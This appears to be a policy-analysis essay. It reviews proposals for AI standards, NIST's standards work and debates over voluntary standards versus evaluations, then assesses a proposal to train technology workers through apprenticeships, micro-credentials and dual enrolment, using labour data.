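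Between 1981 and 2010, OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard, according to a government audit that Narayanan and colleagues cite. Workers or businesses then challenged almost every standard in court. On that schedule, an AI standard begun in late 2019, before GPT-3 existed, would appear in late 2026.

Even a finished standard may not work, as the report's discussion of LEED illustrates. Under its fifth takeaway, the report cites a 2014 study as evidence of LEED's environmental benefit. The study found that LEED buildings produced 50 percent less greenhouse gas from water consumption than conventional ones, 48 percent less from solid waste and 5 percent less from transport. But under its sixth takeaway, the report cites a 2019 paper on energy and water efficiency and says LEED may be less tightly linked to environmental outcomes than people had thought.

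The two findings are compatible, but the first sounds more impressive than it is. The percentages apply to three separate sources of emissions and leave out the energy that a building uses for heating, cooling and lighting. If water accounted for 5 percent of a building's emissions, waste for 5 percent and transport for 30 percent, the three savings would cut its total emissions by only 6.4 percent. Developers who choose LEED may also already care more about the environment than those who don't. The authors acknowledge that commercial incentives and public pressure make LEED's own effect hard to isolate, but they should have attached that warning to the figures.

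AI standards could fail in the same way. A company could satisfy every item on a checklist without anyone measuring the most important risk.

The sixth takeaway is therefore that coordination and regular checks are needed. Under Recommendation 10, standards bodies would hold biannual summits so that regulators in different sectors don't impose conflicting reviews on the same general-purpose system. The US Green Building Council and the Forest Stewardship Council already coordinate in this way, because building with wood reduces emissions only if the forest is well managed and the timber doesn't travel too far. The authors admit that consulting more people takes more time, so the summits could worsen the delays the authors complain about.

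Under Recommendation 11, NIST would support testbeds, which Congress had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act. AI developers would try to implement a voluntary standard with expert help, while NIST observed how easily they managed it and whether advances in the technology had made the standard out of date. This would reveal which requirements needed clarifying or updating, but only evidence from systems in use can show whether compliance prevents harm.

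### American AI standards work in 2026

By 2026 NIST was working on several of the same problems, though little of this work can be traced to the report. NIST describes the American approach as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary", with government agencies as one group of participants among many. Much of the international drafting happens in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST contributes to more than a dozen of the committee's projects, including one on certification schemes for AI, the subject of Recommendation 6. It also edits a project that sets a common data format for reporting AI incidents.

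A common format would make it easier to pool reports, as envisaged in Recommendation 7, but someone would still have to collect them. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists sharing incident information as future work.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in many places where it used to write "AI". NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) applies the term to the agency's general work on research, testing, guidelines and standards. The new name doesn't seem to limit that work to systems more capable than people.

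NIST's main attempt to speed up standards is its Zero Drafts project. The agency chooses a topic, publishes an outline, gathers comments and releases a full draft, which it later submits to a formal standards body. The body's committee can then start from a text that many people have already criticised. The pilot was producing documents on two of the four topics NIST had offered. The project is probably a better answer to the delay than the portal in Recommendation 9, because outsiders comment on proposed wording instead of announcing their own achievements.

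The closest development to Recommendation 11 came in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The platform would test models, whereas the proposed testbeds would have tested the standards themselves.

Other work is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents and defences against them. The draft is intended to inform later standards and is open for comment until 18 December. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a system adds to what people could do without it.

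### Whether standards can govern AI

Narayanan and colleagues assume that standards are a good way to govern AI and ask how to improve them. Mueller and Yoo defend that assumption. They claim only that private voluntary standards are better than the realistic alternative, government regulation. They argue that companies know the technology better than officials do, that several standards can compete, and that a standard can cross borders more easily than a law.

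They also think standards adapt faster than laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and a vetoed California bill set its threshold at 10^26. Then DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computing. The criticism of fixed thresholds is fair, but a number in a voluntary standard would have become outdated just as quickly. The speed advantage is also smaller than it sounds. NIST began its Zero Drafts project because people involved in AI standards wanted some of them sooner.

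Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can dominate the drafting. If civil society groups make up 15 percent of a committee and most of them object, the other 85 percent can still declare a consensus. They propose requiring consensus within each group of participants, which would give civil society groups a veto but make decisions slower.

The bigger problem is that companies can ignore a voluntary standard. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt strict standards to avoid regulation. They add that companies already face discrimination and negligence law, under which a court may treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Their point about existing law is solid, but the threat of regulation must be believable for companies to adopt strict standards to avoid it. Yoo's own 2026 article describes governments in four major jurisdictions becoming less willing to regulate,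 which weakens the case for relying on voluntary standards alone.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that much of what passes for AI standards consists of evaluations. A standard usually comes from a deliberate process in which experts and affected groups reach a consensus. An evaluation measures how a system performs on a particular task, and the companies that sell AI design many of these evaluations. Evaluations in other fields check whether a product meets an agreed standard, but Abdu and Jacobs contend that in AI they have come first and taken the standard's place, which gives companies authority they haven't earned.

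One of their examples is NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Evaluations remained central to its work. NIST itself distinguishes consensus standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies publish, and the distinction is sound. A buyer can't tell from a high score on a safety test whether a system is safe enough, because there is no agreed pass mark.

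Abdu and Jacobs conclude that standards should come before evaluations. Mueller and Yoo warn against standardising too early. They cite the network architecture that ISO planned in detail in the 1980s, which lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already shown to work. The right order probably depends on the risk. People disagree about what counts as acceptable on bias or child safety, and they have to settle that before a score means much. Testers can measure resistance to hacking before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

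## Training a technology workforce without relying on four-year degrees

Writing standards and testing against them takes trained people, and new chip factories need technicians. In *Qualified to Compete*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Seymour (2023) argued that the United States was looking for such people too narrowly. Three of her four proposals were for Congress. *Rethinking STEM Credentialing*, a response on the blog Outside the Beltway, noted that she had recently started work there.

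### The case against relying on degrees

Seymour treats skills as a matter of national security. The 2022 export controls barred Americans from helping China develop or produce advanced chips, which she takes as an admission that know-how matters as well as equipment. China has four times the population of the United States and was graduating more people in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). She cites a CSET estimate that by 2025 China would produce almost twice as many STEM doctorates.

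Her policy conclusion depends more on the fact that 62 percent of Americans over 25 had no bachelor's degree in 2021. If employers and governments treat the degree as the main route into technical work, they rule out most adults, including many who could learn a technical job in much less than four years.

Seymour's methods don't quite address a lead in doctorates, which is a lead in research, because a six-month certificate can't train a research scientist. They suit technicians better. A month after her article, Sam Howell of CNAS published *Technology Competition* (2023), which cites a forecast that the American chip industry would be short of 300,000 engineers and nearly 90,000 skilled technicians by 2030. According to Howell, more than 60 percent of jobs in a chip factory don't require a college degree, but a quantum specialist may need up to ten years of education and training after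 school. Seymour's methods therefore directly address the shortage of technicians, which is real but probably smaller than the shortage of more highly educated workers.

### Micro-credentials, apprenticeships and dual enrolment

Seymour's first method is the micro-credential, a certificate for a specific skill. Courses last from a few weeks to several semesters and are open to people of any age. They would help workers whose skills are out of date, or who have lost a job in one part of the technology industry and want to move to another.

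Apprenticeships combine paid work with classes, giving beginners the experience they need to get a first job. Americans associate them mainly with the skilled trades. Seymour wanted to extend them to entry-level technical jobs such as software engineering, and to high school students. She also thought apprentices would learn to communicate and work in a team, skills they would need if they later became managers.

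Dual enrolment lets high school students take university courses. Seymour saw it as an answer to the shortage of qualified science teachers, since students could learn from university specialists and schools wouldn't have to find their own. Students who never went on to a degree would still get some rigorous training. But dual enrolment eases the shortage only if the university supplies the teacher. Many American programmes use high school teachers for the college courses, so the schools still have to find qualified staff.

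### Two doubtful figures

In support of micro-credentials, Seymour writes that 85 percent of STEM jobs "are expected to come into existence by 2030". This can't be right, because if every existing STEM job survived, the total would have to grow almost sevenfold in seven years. In the same article, she cites an official forecast of just over 500,000 new computer jobs in a decade.

The number almost certainly comes from the Institute for the Future's *The next era of human|machine partnerships* (2017), a forecast written for the computer company Dell. Experts at a workshop in March 2017 estimated that around 85 percent of the jobs "today's learners" would be doing in 2030 did not exist yet. The estimate covered jobs of every kind, but only for those learners, and the institute left open whether the forecast would come true. Dell Technologies' *Realizing 2030* (2017) shortened the claim to 85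 percent of all jobs in 2030. A reporter who checked the claim for Chalkbeat's *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017) found no specific sourcing behind it. Seymour's article presents it as a claim about STEM.

Her other figure, that AI could by some estimates replace 300 million jobs, has a better source. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They added up the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do. If AI could do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that would count as one full-time job, even if all four people stayed employed.

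Goldman Sachs economists estimated in their baseline that AI would replace 7 percent of current US jobs, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. These shares depend on an illustrative assumption that AI replaces a worker if it can do at least half of the job. The bank's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, also says that AI is more likely to complement most jobs than to replace them.

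The estimate may still prove too low, because the economists assumed, based on the technology of early 2023, that AI could handle tasks only up to level four on a seven-point scale of difficulty. But the 300 million figure was never a forecast of jobs lost. Seymour's case for flexible training doesn't depend on either number and would have been stronger without them.

### American and immigrant talent

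Seymour acknowledges that the United States "has benefitted from a vibrant foreign talent base". She argues that American industry will still face shortages because China has so many more people. The rest of her article is about training Americans.

Rasser, who had worked with Seymour at CNAS, had emphasized immigration instead. In CNAS's *America Desperately Needs AI Talent, Immigrants Included* (2019), he called highly skilled immigrants indispensable and warned that developing a new generation of American-born AI engineers would take decades. Seymour's short courses train people faster, but mostly for jobs other than AI engineering.

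Howell's position is closer to Seymour's. The CNAS report focuses on people the technology industry tends to overlook, such as rural Americans and those without degrees, but Howell also counts immigration among the country's main advantages over China. Howell cites research crediting immigrants, who were 16 percent of American inventors, with 36 percent of the country's innovation over three decades. About 77 percent of the foreign students who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017. Howell warned that complicated immigration law threatened this advantage.

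China's larger population supports Rasser's case for recruiting foreign talent better than Seymour's case for training more Americans. Training can't make up for having a quarter as many people, but the United States can recruit from the rest of the world, and Seymour notes that China struggles to attract foreign talent. Chip factories also need workers whom researcher visas won't supply, so it makes sense to pursue both policies.

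### Evidence on apprenticeships and credentials

The best evidence on the kind of apprenticeship she favours comes from CSET's *The State of AI-Related Apprenticeships*, in which Koslosky and Feldgoise (2025) counted 19,257 new apprentices in AI-related occupations in Labor Department records for 2013 to 2023. The most common occupations were application developer, computer programmer and cybersecurity support technician. A job counts as AI-related if it involves skills that could be used to help build or run an AI system, so many of these apprentices may never work on AI.

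Programmes took on 155 apprentices in AI-related occupations in 2013 and 4,047 in 2023. The yearly intake rose by 191 percent between 2020 and 2022, then fell markedly in 2023, probably in part because a federal drive to recruit cybersecurity apprentices had ended. Even in the peak year of 2022, AI-related occupations accounted for only 2.4 percent of new civilian apprentices.

Of the technology apprentices no longer enrolled, 68 percent had completed their programmes, compared with 41 percent of all civilian apprentices. This is encouraging, but the comparison overstates the technology programmes' advantage because most of them last about a year. The calculation leaves out anyone still enrolled. Suppose 100 people start a four-year electrician's apprenticeship and 20 drop out in the first year. The completion rate after that year is zero, because nobody has had time to finish, while a one-year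 programme already has graduates. Recent entrants to long programmes therefore lower the overall average. People also have less time to quit a short programme.

The records support Seymour's hope that apprenticeships would reach people the usual routes miss. Black Americans made up 23 percent of AI-related apprentices, against 12 percent of all civilian apprentices. But the data don't show how many apprentices went on to stable, well-paid jobs, which matters most for her argument. Koslosky and Feldgoise also say someone needs to measure this.

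Most of the evidence on short credentials is about their popularity. Manno (2025), in *The Growth of Earn and Learn Apprenticeship Degrees*, cites a 28.9 percent rise in enrolment in certificate and similar programmes since 2019. About 1.6 million high school students were in dual enrolment in the autumn of 2024. Third Way's *Driving Without a Map* points out that students choosing among thousands of certificates have little information for comparing their cost or the jobs they lead to. Howell reports that 83 percent of coding bootcamp graduates were working in jobs that used what they had learned, but the figure excludes dropouts.

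Employers also have to accept the alternatives. Seymour was encouraged that many states were removing degree requirements from jobs, but dropping a requirement from an advertisement may have little effect on hiring. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute estimated in 2024 that such changes had affected fewer than one in 700 hires the year before.

### Whether the first jobs will still exist

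Seymour wanted her apprenticeship programme to guarantee participants a job that matched their experience. No government can promise this unless the host companies commit to hiring, and AI may be giving those companies less reason to hire beginners.

In 2025, Stanford economists used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development. Employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since generative AI spread, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. The cause is disputed, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom.

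The finding is still a serious problem for Seymour's plan. The economists found the decline in work like application development and computer programming, which are two of the most common AI-related apprenticeships. A company that no longer wants junior programmers is unlikely to train apprentice programmers. Apprenticeships for chip technicians look safer, since much of that work is physical.

Apprenticeship could also become more useful if AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from. Companies would then need another way to develop experienced staff, and could treat an apprentice's early months as training, without expecting much output. But each company would save money by letting its competitors do the training, which is a good argument for the shared funding that Seymour proposed.

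### What the government has done

Her first proposal was for the White House to update its 2018 STEM education strategy and use it to promote the three methods. The National Science and Technology Council published the update in November 2024 as the *Federal Strategic Plan for Advancing STEM Education and Cultivating STEM Talent* (2024). Seymour deserves little credit for this, because the law already required a new plan every five years. The plan's executive summary mentions none of her methods, although the plan has sections on training and recruiting federal and national workers. President Biden left office two months after it came out. CSET's *Workforce* notes that the Trump administration has since linked its AI Action Plan to two executive orders of April 2025, one of them on AI education.

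Seymour also wanted Congress to create a national technology apprenticeship programme, run by the states, which would share the cost with the companies that took on apprentices. The closest development has been an attempt to expand the general apprenticeship system. President Trump kept this policy from the Biden administration, Hsu (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump set a target of 1 million apprenticeships. Here's how that's going*. The second April 2025 order set a goal of one million "new active apprentices", and Work Shift's *One million apprentices, two years to go* describes the resulting confusion over what that meant. Officials moved from counting a million new apprentices to counting a million active ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Losing Ground on Key Trump Jobs Initiative*.

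Progress toward one million apprentices looks very different depending on whether the target counts new apprentices or active ones. By April 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor had counted more than 386,000 new apprentices since the president took office, or about 26,000 a month. At that pace the millionth would register in the spring of 2028, well within his term. The Washington Times (2025) reported about 678,000 active apprentices in mid-2025, a number that rises only if more people join than finish or quit. *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships*, from the workforce nonprofit JFF, describes growth as slowing and levelling off.

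Funding for apprenticeships has not kept up with the ambition. Congress approved $285 million, the same as the year before. The president had asked for a $3 billion training fund with a tenth reserved for apprenticeships, which would have guaranteed them only $15 million more. The Labor Department has separately offered $145 million in grants that pay for results, in fields that include AI, information technology and semiconductors, according to The Washington Times (2026). These grants are fairly close to what Seymour wanted, but technology companies must compete for them with shipbuilders and hospitals.

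Her third proposal was a fund for technology that teaches or identifies skills. It could pay for online and virtual reality courses, digital records of what a person can do, and software like the Pentagon's GigEagle, which uses AI to match people to short projects. Howell suggested a similar Labor Department website to match job seekers with employers in each critical technology. It is unclear whether Congress has acted on the fund. Third Way's *Building the Map* proposes a national credential data system built on state registries. This would help with the digital records, the most useful part of Seymour's idea, because they help employers only if employers know what the credentials in them are worth.

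It is also unclear whether Congress commissioned the study she wanted on the future of blue-collar jobs. She worried that older workers with few digital skills would lose out as younger ones retrained. The concern is reasonable, but the Goldman Sachs estimates behind her 300 million figure suggest that AI threatened office clerks more than builders, and a study limited to blue-collar work would leave the clerks out. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 46 percent of the work in office and administrative jobs, 6 percent in construction and 4 percent in maintenance. They assumed that AI could not do physical or outdoor work, so better robots could raise the figures for construction and maintenance.
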